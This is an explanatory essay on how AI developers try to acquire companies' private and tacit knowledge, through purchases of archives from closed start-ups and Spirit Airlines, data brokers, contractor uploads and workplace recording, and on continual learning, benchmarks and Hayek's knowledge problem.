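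When a new product causes a new problem, past records contain no examples of it, so somebody has to find the first solution. In the support study, the best workers followed the tool's suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they write fewer replies of their own, later versions of the tool will have fewer new solutions to learn from.

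## Can AI developers buy or collect what firms keep private?

One company's records may hold too few cases of a problem to teach a model how to solve it, but the records of several hundred companies might hold enough. These records are already codified, so the main obstacle is that their owners keep them private. Some owners have begun to sell them, and demand from AI developers appeared suddenly in 2025, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Developers also collect private work from contractors, their own staff and, to a disputed extent, their customers.

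### Archives of closed companies

A company that has shut down loses little by selling its files. SimpleClosure, an American firm that handles the paperwork when start-ups close, helps founders sell source code, emails, documents and conversations from chat programs such as Slack. Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, cites a Forbes report that SimpleClosure arranged nearly 100 of these deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. The deals brought in more than $1 million in total, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*. If the total was close to $1 million, the average deal was worth little more than $10,000, and deals near $100,000 must have been rare.

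By October 2026, SimpleClosure had handled over 150 deals, and the company forecast that it would return more than $10 million to founders by the end of the year. That forecast implies much higher prices or many more deals than before. One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his cryptocurrency start-up's code. VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026) reports that he expected about $15,000 more for two and a half years of work files.

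The largest sale to become public involved Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal business data with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, a company that supplies data and expert workers to AI developers, bid $7.5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Google buys Spirit Airlines data for AI training for just $10 million* lists 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 7.2 billion records of competitors' flights, along with files on revenue, aircraft operations and audits. The sale excluded the airline's 97.5 million passenger profiles. According to a court notice described in Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models*, the purpose is to improve Google's language models and other products.

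A judge approved the sale on 17 November, as Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports. Even if the emails and messages accounted for the whole price, Google paid less than two cents for each:

$10 million ÷ 600 million ≈ $0.017

Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* asks whether a failed company's files are the best preparation for succeeding in business. They may well be a poor guide to strategy, but developers mostly want agents that can do routine work, which a failed company may have done competently. An airline, for example, can set its fares badly and still schedule its crews and repair its aircraft well.

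### Offers to companies still in business

Micro1, a competitor of Mercor, announced in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion within a year on company data and resell it to AI developers. It pays between $100,000 and $2 million for a mid-sized company's data, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Inc. Russia. The budget would cover 500 companies at the highest price or 10,000 at the lowest. Micro1 has not shown how much data it has bought.

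Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, says about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore a sale. At that rate, 73,000 would apply in a year, many more than the budget could cover. *Don't Delete Your Old Slack* (Small, 2026) notes that small companies seldom qualify because they produce too little data.

Companies known to have sold their data include VanHack, a recruitment firm, which sold its Slack messages, customer database and internal documents, and a marketing agency, which sold design files and checklists. Neither disclosed the price. Micro1 usually tries to license all of a company's data so that a model can reproduce an employee's work from beginning to end.

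A firm too small to have a valuable archive can sell its judgement instead. The Information reports that Micro1 approached Robby Hogle, who runs a heating and ventilation company with 14 employees in Michigan. He gives AI models tedious jobs from his own office, such as processing suppliers' invoices and doing the payroll, then ranks the results without knowing who made each model. According to the article's headline, such companies receive $150,000.

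Brokers have also written to companies unprompted. Steven Levy, a journalist at Wired, received offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million for copies of his employer's emails, documents and messages. One broker raised the figure to $2 million if the sale included call transcripts, which would capture some of what people say at work but never write down. The figures came from the brokers, who also claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI pay such sums to media companies. Anthropic told Wired that it does not buy the workflows of active companies like Wired, according to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026). The reported answer does not cover whether Anthropic buys simulations that other firms have built from such records.

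Nobody has reliably measured the market's size. Ansari estimates that AI developers, other businesses and robotics companies spend $40 billion to $50 billion a year on data, a figure that Wired could not verify. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that the research firm Gartner forecasts spending of $6.48 billion on AI data in 2027. Ansari may be counting more kinds of data than Gartner, but he also has an interest in making the market look large. Both figures cover much more than company archives.

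### Contractors, experts and recorded staff

Developers can also get private work from the people who did it. Liberal.gr, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a supplier of training data, have asked contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. In a presentation, OpenAI asked for the file itself, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or code repository, rather than a summary. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first and directed them to a ChatGPT tool to do this.

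The intellectual property lawyer Evan Brown told Wired that this exposes a developer to great risk, because it has to trust contractors to judge what is confidential. A contractor who used to work in the oven maker's purchasing department could easily make a mistake. He might delete every name and price from a comparison of motor suppliers before uploading it, but leave in the formula for weighing a low price against late deliveries, without realising that the formula was the valuable part.

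Developers can also avoid needing a company's consent by paying experts to invent realistic tasks. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Wired that developers were dissatisfied with this because simulated tasks did not capture the disorder of a real company. Mercor now trades in real company data, so he has a reason to disparage the alternative. His complaint is still plausible, because an expert who writes a task has already decided what the problem is and which files matter, while the purchasing manager often has to work out both from a passing remark.

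Employers can record work that would otherwise leave no file. A log of mouse movements might show that the manager opened a cheap quotation, looked at it for eight seconds and closed it, a decision no email would mention. Meta installed software on employees' laptops that captured their keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train its AI. Its chief technology officer told staff that they could not opt out, and more than 1,500 of them signed a petition against it, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, a blog post on the trade in workplace data. Meta responded by adding a button that paused the recording for 30 minutes and by exempting a small group of employees.

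Meta suspended the programme in June 2026 after it emerged that employees across the company could see the recordings. The recordings reportedly included private conversations and performance records. Meta says participation will be optional if the programme returns. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told staff in August that it would train its Grok model on their data.

### How an archive becomes a simulated workplace

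A developer could train a model to predict the next word of old emails, but much of the demand comes from reinforcement learning. A model needs somewhere to practise for this, so developers use simulated offices, which the industry calls reinforcement learning gyms. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on them, according to Jacobs.

If the oven maker sold its archive, a builder of these simulations might proceed as follows:

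1. The builder copies everything in the company's systems up to a chosen date, such as 1 March, and sets aside everything later.
2. Software replaces the names of people and firms, always in the same way, so that "Supplier 17" in an email is also "Supplier 17" in the price history.
3. The builder loads the files into working copies of the company's email, chat and database programs.
4. Someone writes tasks, such as finding out whether the motors for April will arrive on time and arranging a substitute if they won't, and decides how to score the results.
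5. An agent attempts each task many times, and the training software adjusts the model to favour the actions that scored well.

Replacing names consistently matters because a task may depend on information in several places. An agent cannot discover that a supplier's promises are unreliable unless it can match his emails to the delivery records. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* reports that the terms of the Spirit sale require the contractor removing the names to preserve these links between emails, technical support requests and code changes.

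The records after 1 March can help score the agent. If they show that the motors came three weeks late, an agent that reported no problem should lose marks. But they show only what followed from the staff's choices. A task with five decisions and three options for each has 3⁵ = 243 possible courses, and the archive contains the outcome of only one. If the agent calls a supplier whom the purchasing manager never called, the builder has to write rules for the supplier's reply or have another language model play the supplier. The agent may then become skilled at bargaining with a language model in ways that may not work with a real supplier.

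Real archives lack some of the mistakes found in invented ones, such as references to dates that never existed. Ansari, whose company sells these simulations, argues that testing models accurately requires the noise of a real office. But no company has published a comparison between training on real archives and training on the alternatives. High prices therefore reflect buyers' hopes and are not evidence that the archives improve models.

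The process also removes much of the local knowledge, so the developer is mainly buying examples of how people work. A model that has practised on the oven maker's files may have learned how to check a supplier's record, but it won't know which real firm is "Supplier 17", and any offer of spare motors in the files will have expired.

### Paying for information before seeing it

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described a difficulty with selling information. A buyer cannot know what information is worth until he has it, but once he has it he no longer needs to pay. Someone selling the news that a firm has forty spare motors would face this problem. If the seller named the firm, the buyer could telephone it directly, and if he didn't, the buyer could not tell whether the news was worth anything.

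Arrow's paradox is less severe for a large archive. A developer can't absorb 100 million emails by glancing at them, and gets most of their value only by training a model on them. A seller can therefore show a sample under a confidentiality agreement and withhold the rest. It can also describe the archive without opening it. Sunset, a rival of SimpleClosure, values an archive by the company's number of employees, its years in operation, the volume of data it holds and how the staff used their software.

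These measures reveal little about the content. Nick Heiner builds simulations at Surge AI, another data company. He looks for varied and detailed conversations, including disagreements and hard decisions. He thinks one company's chat history, if rich in these, can be more valuable than all of another company's chats, emails and calendars. He says buyers quote very different prices because they disagree about how many useful tasks they can get from, say, 100,000 lines of code.

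Good archives can stay off the market when buyers cannot judge their quality. Suppose half of all archives are worth $1 million to a developer and half are worth $100,000, and only the owners know which they have. A developer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $550,000. An owner who wants at least $700,000 for a good archive will refuse, although both sides would gain from a sale at $800,000. Only the poor archives remain for sale, and the price falls to $100,000. Economists call this adverse selection. Samples and inspections reduce it, but they cost money and reveal some of the information being sold.

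### Why the best secrets are the least likely to be sold

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2020) start from the fact that many firms can use the same data at once, whereas only one can use a particular machine. Society may therefore gain if data circulates widely, but they find that firms may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them. The oven maker could sell its delivery records and still plan with them, but it might lose its advantage if a model trained on them gave rival manufacturers the same advice.

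The company can compare the price with the profit it puts at risk. If its private knowledge earns an extra profit of *π* a year for *n* years, the discount rate is *r*, and a sale would destroy a share *λ* of that profit, the cost of selling is

*λπ* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) / *r*

Suppose a broker offers $1 million, the advantage would otherwise last ten years, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The table gives the break-even value of *λ* for three invented cases.

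| What the files contain | Extra profit a year | Value over ten years | Loss at which $1 million is no longer enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine paperwork | $20,000 | $123,000 | Never |
| Good buying methods | $300,000 | $1.84 million | 54% of the profit |
| An exceptional method | $2 million | $12.3 million | 8% of the profit |

A company with only routine paperwork should sell even if the sale would destroy its whole advantage, while the owner of the exceptional method should refuse if she expects to lose even a tenth of hers. At any given price, the firms most willing to sell are those whose knowledge earns them least. For a company that has closed, *π* is zero, which helps explain why closed start-ups were early sellers.

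Micro1 offers more for larger and more unusual collections of data, but buyers may still be unable to pay enough. A method for catching payroll errors is useful to dentists and hotels as well as oven makers, so a developer could earn money from it in many trades without hurting the seller. But if a method that lets one oven maker undercut three others spread to all four, competition would push down the price of ovens, and most of the benefit would go to bakeries. The developer could not easily charge the bakeries, so it might never recover a payment of $12.3 million, even if the method was worth more than that to the public.

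A firm's decision also depends on what it expects its competitors to do. If the oven maker believed that a rival would soon sell similar records, it might expect its good buying methods to remain an advantage for only two more years. Those methods would then be worth about $521,000, so it should accept $1 million even if the sale destroyed all of that value. Micro1's revenue chief, William Almeida, tells clients that early sellers receive a premium that latecomers will miss. He may be right, but he profits if companies believe him. Some offers allow 48 hours for an answer, which is little time to estimate what a competitor might learn from ten years of email.

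### What a company has the right to sell

A company may hold a file without having the right to sell it. The oven maker has the email in which a supplier admits to trouble at its second plant, but that email may contain the supplier's confidential information. Mondaq's *Selling Company Data For AI Training*, a legal guide, warns that emails and chats often include material covered by agreements with other companies. Software makers may also have claims. One objected to the Spirit sale because it considered the records its program had generated to be its own property. Slack's terms prohibit outside application providers from training language models on data they extract through its API.

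Selling can also weaken a company's legal protection for its private information. Information counts as a trade secret in American law only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so selling pricing methods or source code may put that status at risk. A strict confidentiality clause might preserve it but would be hard to enforce, because the company would have to show that a rival's chatbot had learned a method from the company's files and not from some other source. A sale may also end the company's right to keep its lawyers' advice out of court.

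Privacy law adds conditions. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training on data may be unfair or deceptive. In California, workplace data that identifies people counts as personal information, and a company that sells it must notify those people and let them opt out. These rules don't cover data the company has de-identified, which requires technical safeguards, a public promise not to re-identify anyone, and contracts that bind the recipients.

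Conversations are much harder to de-identify than rows in a database. Software can delete a column of names, but an email may mention a colleague's hospital appointment or divorce in words no one anticipated. Ansari admits that anonymisation is not foolproof. Bobby Samuels, who runs the data seller Protege, told Forbes that poorly treated data could leak into a model's output. Both men make money from these sales, so they are more credible when they admit risks than when they offer reassurance.

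Some people offer to sell data they do not own, despite the rules. Heiner told Business Insider that a group had offered him a large company's code for millions of dollars, and that he concluded the group had no right to sell it.

### Employees' lack of a say

Employees wrote most of the messages in these archives, but they are unlikely to receive a share of the price or a vote on the sale. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, says it is an "ethically gray area" whether employees who agree to workplace data collection have also agreed to a later sale. VanHack's chief executive said the extra income had strengthened his employees' confidence, and the head of the marketing agency reported no complaints. Both had sold data, and their accounts don't show what the employees would have said in private.

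Spirit's former flight attendants won more protection because they had a union and a court had to approve the sale. The union objected, and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. Google then agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, will check the de-identified data. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November.

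These terms protect the flight attendants' privacy but do not address another concern of the union's president, Sara Nelson, that the data is valuable for training models to replace workers. The former staff of a small start-up usually have no union and no hearing, and may never learn of the sale.

Selling archives could also change what firms write down in the future. If the purchasing manager learned that a broker might buy her messages, she might start phoning her deputy about doubtful suppliers instead of writing to him. The company would still have new messages to sell, but they would contain less of the information that made the earlier ones worth buying.

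### What developers learn from their customers

A company that never sells its files may still send many of them to a chatbot. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for businesses, it said that its models "don't learn from your usage". Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, accepts this but argues that OpenAI itself learns from customers' usage, because he reads the contract as letting OpenAI use de-identified and aggregated customer data to improve its products. Chavez is an investor who also runs a privacy software firm, so he benefits if businesses worry about this.

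His best evidence is a study OpenAI published in 2026, which sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations by task and job title and matched them with the organisations' financial results. A developer could learn from such data that purchasing departments often ask for help with late deliveries, and could build training tasks accordingly, but it would not learn what the oven maker paid for motors.

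Chavez also points to a dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and a colleague had been working on it with the help of OpenAI's tools when OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. Two days later, it said an internal review had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. No outsider has confirmed this. OpenAI also said that rumours of a breakthrough had led it to put about 10,000 agents to work on the problem. Learning that someone was close to a result was apparently valuable in itself, and a contract that bars training on a customer's prompts would not prevent a developer from learning this.

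Such a contract gives the oven maker an alternative to selling its ordinary business records. The company can let a model use its price history to answer the purchasing manager's questions without adding that history to a model that its competitors also use.

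## Can an AI system pick up the missing knowledge on the job or by experiment?

A company that refuses to sell its records can still let an AI system learn on the job, as it does with new employees. A purchasing agent who joins the oven maker from another industry knows nothing about its suppliers. After a year she is good at the job, because she has read the files, questioned her colleagues, tried things out and remembered her mistakes.

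In *The Curious Language Model*, Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) classify the knowledge a model lacks by how the model would have to obtain it. Documentary knowledge is in files that software can search. Institutional knowledge, such as who at a company can get a new product approved, is known to people who have not written it down. Nobody has experimental knowledge yet, so someone has to run a trial to obtain it.

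The customer-support tool seems to have picked up some habits of good workers from transcripts, so Cooper and colleagues go too far in holding that a model can learn institutional knowledge only by questioning the people who have it. They are also too hopeful about questioning, which may not bring out tacit knowledge.

### Reading the files and asking the staff

The usual way to give a model access to company files is retrieval:

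1. Software cuts the files into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When someone asks whether the April motors will be late, the software turns the question into numbers in the same way.
3. It finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question and puts them in the model's context.
4. The model answers from those passages.

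Retrieval can miss a relevant passage that doesn't resemble the question. For example, if someone asks why a shipment of motors is late, retrieval may miss a memo about a town's main road closing for repairs. The closure may have caused the delay, but the memo mentions neither motors nor delays.

One remedy is to give the model all of a firm's written records. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, several models now accept one to two million tokens at a time. Suppose the oven maker's 50 office staff each wrote 20 emails a day for ten years, with 50 words in each. That makes 2.5 million emails, or about 156 million tokens. A two-million-token context would hold little more than 1 per cent of them. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, context lengths are growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a model could take in the whole archive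 at once in about 16 months, but Epoch AI also warns that reading so much could be very slow and expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

A model can also question the staff, though their time costs money. Cooper and colleagues designed a program, CuriosiTree, that weighs what each possible step would reveal against its cost:

value of a step = *H*(now) − expected *H*(afterwards) − *λ* × cost

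*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and *λ* converts cost into the same unit. Suppose an agent thinks the motors are equally likely to be late or on time, so *H* is 1 bit. The costs in this invented example are already in bits.

| Step | Agent's confidence afterwards | Uncertainty removed | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the delivery records | 80% | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
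| Ask the purchasing manager | 95% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The agent should ask the manager. If she is busy and the penalty for interrupting her is 0.50, the value of asking falls to 0.21 and the agent should search the records first.

In simulated medical diagnosis, CuriosiTree reached accurate diagnoses at a lower cost than simpler methods of choosing the next step. But a language model answered its questions, so the test has the same weakness as the one Zuin and colleagues ran with simulated employees, which is that real people may tire of being asked and simulated ones don't.

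### How well models use what they are given

The right documents are of little use to a model that cannot apply them. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test this ability. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that no model should have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The material contains everything a model needs to solve the tasks, and without it a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of them.

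Given the material, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. One task supplied the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user demanded an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote omitted the required airspace request and the drone's number.

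These scores understate the models' ability, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its requirements, and tasks have about 17 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 96 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve an average task only half the time. In a later run, GPT-5.1 met 76 per cent of the individual requirements and solved 22.6 per cent of the tasks. An employer might accept a draft with one mistake from a new buyer, but not if the mistake was a serious one, such as ordering the wrong motor.

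That later run comes from *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), in which Zhong, Li and colleagues tried to find out what goes wrong. They tested twelve methods from earlier research, including several kinds of retrieval, and none raised the score by more than a point. They concluded that the models mostly miss local rules, such as a prescribed label or a check the manual requires, which the user's question seldom mentions.

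But local rules also make up most of the test. The figures that Zhong and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.1 met about 77 per cent of the local rules, compared with 76 per cent of all requirements, so it did no worse on local rules than on the other requirements.

Their remedy was to have the model list the rules in the material before it started, then write an answer, check it against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1 per cent, while a general instruction to criticise its own work, with the same amount of computing, did not help. When asked to list the rules, the model found about 94 per cent of those that the test would check, but it failed to apply some of them when doing the task.

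Models did worst on tasks where they had to work out a rule from data, scoring 11.8 per cent on average, about six points lower than on the other tasks. This matters for tacit knowledge because a company could put examples of its manager's decisions in a model's context without anyone explaining them, but the model would have to find the pattern itself.

AI models also do poorly on everyday records. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses material such as messy group chats, the best of ten models solved 19.3 per cent of the tasks. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do much better.

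### Patel and Lambert on building up experience

A language model has to be given the note about the pallets in every conversation, while a new buyer needs to be told only once.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called AI models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. He argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

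Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also points out that AI developers pay for simulated offices in which models practise using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He reasons that this would be a waste of money if models could soon learn on the job. But developers might find it cheaper to teach common tools once than to have every copy learn them. Patel accepts this for browsers, but says that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this, but Patel replies that no laboratory would build a new training process for every small task that depends on how the laboratory prepares its slides.

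Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the problem is a distraction. In a reply that Transformer quotes, he expects developers to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it" by scaling existing systems further. On this view, a model with a long context and good notes does not need to change its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* defends a similar position for most practical purposes.

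Much of the dispute depends on which knowledge a job requires. A one-line note about the pallets would help a model as much as remembering them helps the new buyer. The same is true of most codified and local knowledge, but not of the manager's ability to hear when a promise is false. The investment firm a16z's *Why we need continual learning* reports a similar argument, that knowledge too tacit to put into words may have to go into a model's weights. But a model's context can hold recordings or transcripts as well as advice, so the argument does not rule out Lambert's approach.

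### Do models improve with practice?

Two tests measure whether models with notes or a long context get better as they go along. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives a system a series of related tasks, such as answering questions about an unfamiliar database or playing poker against an opponent with predictable habits. It then compares the system with a copy that starts afresh each time:

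gain = score with experience − score without it

All twelve systems improved with experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gain, 0.24 on a scale where 1 is roughly the distance from the system's score without experience to a reference ceiling. Its gain was smaller, 0.18, in a version that used a notepad, which fits Patel's suspicion that notes lose part of what happened. The newest models in the test were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

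Later models appear to learn more. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure card-based board game ten times and take notes. Epoch AI takes the better of a model's last two scores, out of 21 objectives, and subtracts the same model's score when it has only two games and no time to learn. In July 2026 the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three.

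Extending the practice to 18 games made little difference. Independent auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes. The auditors thought the set-up might understate what models could do, but Epoch AI kept it because it regards good note-taking as part of the ability it wants to measure.

These results count against the strongest version of Patel's claim, since models do build up some experience without changing their weights. They are less informative about office work, where a buyer improves over years and the task never resets.

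### Changing a model after its release

If a developer trains a released model only on new material, the changes to its weights tend to damage what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model trained further on the oven maker's emails might get better at writing to suppliers but worse at contract law.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material with the new. They can also use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The oven maker could have its own set of extra weights and discard it if it did harm. Transformer reports that this works for small adjustments but not for large new skills.

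Researchers at Google have proposed deeper changes. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, lets some weights change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, forgot less than standard models, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading system. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said it was not a breakthrough, and Google had not tested whether it could acquire new skills in real settings.

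A 2026 system called TTT-Discover changes a model's weights after release by continuing to train it on a single problem. Cunningham lists its results, which include record solutions in mathematics and graphics-chip programs that run up to twice as fast as earlier ones. But the system is designed to find one excellent solution, not to make the model better at its job over time.

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that developers would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026, while Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. The models in Epoch AI's October tests still relied on notes and summaries. Employers may also have reason to prefer notes, because an administrator can read and delete a note but cannot easily find one supplier's confidential information among billions of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests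 done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing.

### Cheap trials and slow ones

By reading, asking and remembering, a model can learn only what somebody already knows or what its own work happens to reveal. Cunningham distinguishes models that share existing knowledge from models that can create new knowledge because developers train them against the real world. Once a knowledge-sharing model has given the expert answer, asking it again adds little. Running a knowledge-creating model for billions of tokens on one problem can be worthwhile if many people can use the solution.

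Making code faster suits this approach very well. The model writes a version of a program, a computer checks that the output is correct and times the program, and the model then tries to improve on the best version so far. In one such task, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 made a program 190 times as fast using its standard software and 427 times as fast using experimental software. The computer's measurements were enough, without explanations or recordings from expert programmers.

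If each trial takes a second, one machine can run 86,400 a day. But an oven maker might want to know whether lending new ovens to bakeries before launch raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, it would need to compare about 390 launches with loans and 390 without, which would take about 390 years at two launches a year.

Quicker signs of success, such as advance orders, would help only if they predicted later sales. Bakers who love an oven in its first week may hate its repair bills by the third year. Testing a product that fails is also expensive, whereas testing a program that turns out to be slow costs almost nothing.

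An AI system could replace some trials by thinking harder about past launches if a few factors explain most of the results. But Cunningham says that a model stops improving on factual questions once it has collected every documented fact. There may be no record of whether bakers in a particular city will pay for a self-cleaning oven.

The purchasing manager's skill lies between these extremes. An agent could predict whether each of the department's 2,000 orders a year would be late and find out within weeks whether it was right. These trials would add little expense, because the deliveries happen anyway. But to learn what she hears in a supplier's voice, the agent would also need to listen to the calls.

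### Can many copies learn faster than firms adopt AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace at which organisations adopt AI limits how fast it can learn. AI has already absorbed much of what people have written, so in their view it must increasingly learn by doing, which it can do only where organisations use it. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A driverless car company, for example, needs many miles on the road to discover rare hazards, but it can safely add cars only as their record improves.

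Patel considers slow adoption mostly an excuse for weak models. He says a truly capable AI worker would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. That would give it the codified knowledge, although the CL-bench results suggest that a model may read a manual and still not follow it.

Patel also describes how a model could learn from more cases than any one employee sees. Copies of it would work at many companies and bring what they learned back to a central model, which would combine it. He expects diminishing returns, because the millionth copy would rarely encounter anything the others had missed.

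To estimate the benefit roughly, suppose that errors fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, as labour hours traditionally do in aircraft production, and that all firms have equally useful experience.

| Firms that pool their experience | Errors, compared with one firm learning alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 500 | 14% |

If contracts bar the developer from training on customers' data, every firm stays in the first row. Ten copies at the oven maker could share everything they learned, but they would still have only its 2,000 orders a year to learn from. Pooling data across firms would help most with rare problems and slow trials.

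Cunningham offers a simple model that shows why firms might insist on such contracts. The firm with the best method earns a profit that depends on its lead over the second best:

profit = (1/*c*₁ − 1/*c*₂)(*L* − 1)

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the labour needed to make one unit with the best and second-best methods, and *L* is the number of workers, each supplying one unit of labour. If the oven maker needs 80 hours for an oven and its closest rival needs 100, every 1,000 hours of hired labour yield a profit worth 2.5 ovens. If the rival learns the better method from a shared model, the profit disappears.

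Confidentiality may restrict AI more than it restricts people. A buyer who moves to a rival firm must leave the price history behind, but she keeps her judgement, and this is one way know-how spreads through a trade. If a developer may not train its model on a customer's data, nothing the model learns while working for that customer carries over to the next one.

Some lessons could still spread without exposing anyone's secrets. "Check whether the quotation includes pallets" is useful to every buyer and reveals little, but a firm may want to protect the name of the supplier who leaves them out. Somebody would have to separate general lessons from secrets reliably, and some lessons, such as a good bargaining method, are both. The table suggests that even ten willing firms could halve their errors, so a trade association or a group of sister companies might get much of the benefit. A corporation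 with 500 factories could pool what they learn without anyone else's permission. That would give it an advantage over a single oven maker that it lacked when experience stayed with individual workers.

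## Could one AI system hold the dispersed knowledge that Hayek described?

A corporation that pools the lessons from 500 factories brings together knowledge that hundreds of separate managers used to hold. Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could do this for a whole economy. He was writing about central planning, but in July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines applied his argument to AI. In a statement that DBx (2026) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, the company said productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", so a "centralized intelligence" would face the same difficulty as a central planner.

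### Hayek's case against central planning

Hayek was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a well-informed planning board could run an economy efficiently. He agreed that if a single mind knew every resource, technique and preference, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But he thought no mind could ever know all this. Hayek's argument has roughly six steps:

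1. All economic activity involves planning, so the question is whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should make their own plans.
2. The better system is the one that makes fuller use of what people know.
3. A committee of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but only scattered individuals know the circumstances of a particular time and place.
4. Statistics are too coarse to convey this local knowledge to a central authority.
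5. Decisions should therefore rest with the people who know the circumstances.
6. Those people also need to know how conditions elsewhere affect them, and they can learn enough of this from prices.

Hayek illustrates the last step with tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, and many switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise. Hardly any of them need to know why the price of tin rose. The oven maker's purchasing manager might see only a slightly higher quote for control boards, whose solder contains tin, and that would be enough to make her compare suppliers again.

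AI has weakened the fourth step. A planner in 1945 had to reduce thousands of reports to a few totals, but a language model can work with the original emails and delivery records. The third step still holds for anything nobody has recorded, such as a telephone call about forty spare motors.

### Two readings of the argument

*Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, an essay by the economist Lynne Kiesling in Knowledge Problem, distinguishes two readings of Hayek's argument. In the complexity knowledge problem, the relevant knowledge already exists but cannot reach a central authority in time. In the contextual knowledge problem, some of it comes into existence only when people trade and choose.

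The forty motors illustrate the complexity problem because they are in a warehouse whether or not anyone knows about them. Kiesling illustrates the contextual problem with a can of sparkling water. Someone asked without any context what they would pay for it may not know. They find out when they are at an airport where a can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or when they have walked five miles on a hot day.

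The 1945 essay is mainly about the complexity problem, though it ends by mentioning that people constantly acquire knowledge as well as communicate it. The contextual problem is clearer in a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), in which Hayek treats competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused.

AI is more relevant to the complexity problem. Cheaper transcription and larger context windows help a central system collect what people already know, but they cannot help it collect preferences people have not yet formed.

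In a 2023 Twitter thread that Kiesling quotes, the economist Daron Acemoglu described Hayek's critique as "computational" and asked whether Hayek would be happy with central planning if planners had vastly more computing power. Acemoglu was questioning the argument, not recommending planning, since he worries that AI will concentrate power. The legal scholar Feng Xiang goes further and claims that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals, in a passage that Robson and Tosi quote in *AI and Political Economy*.

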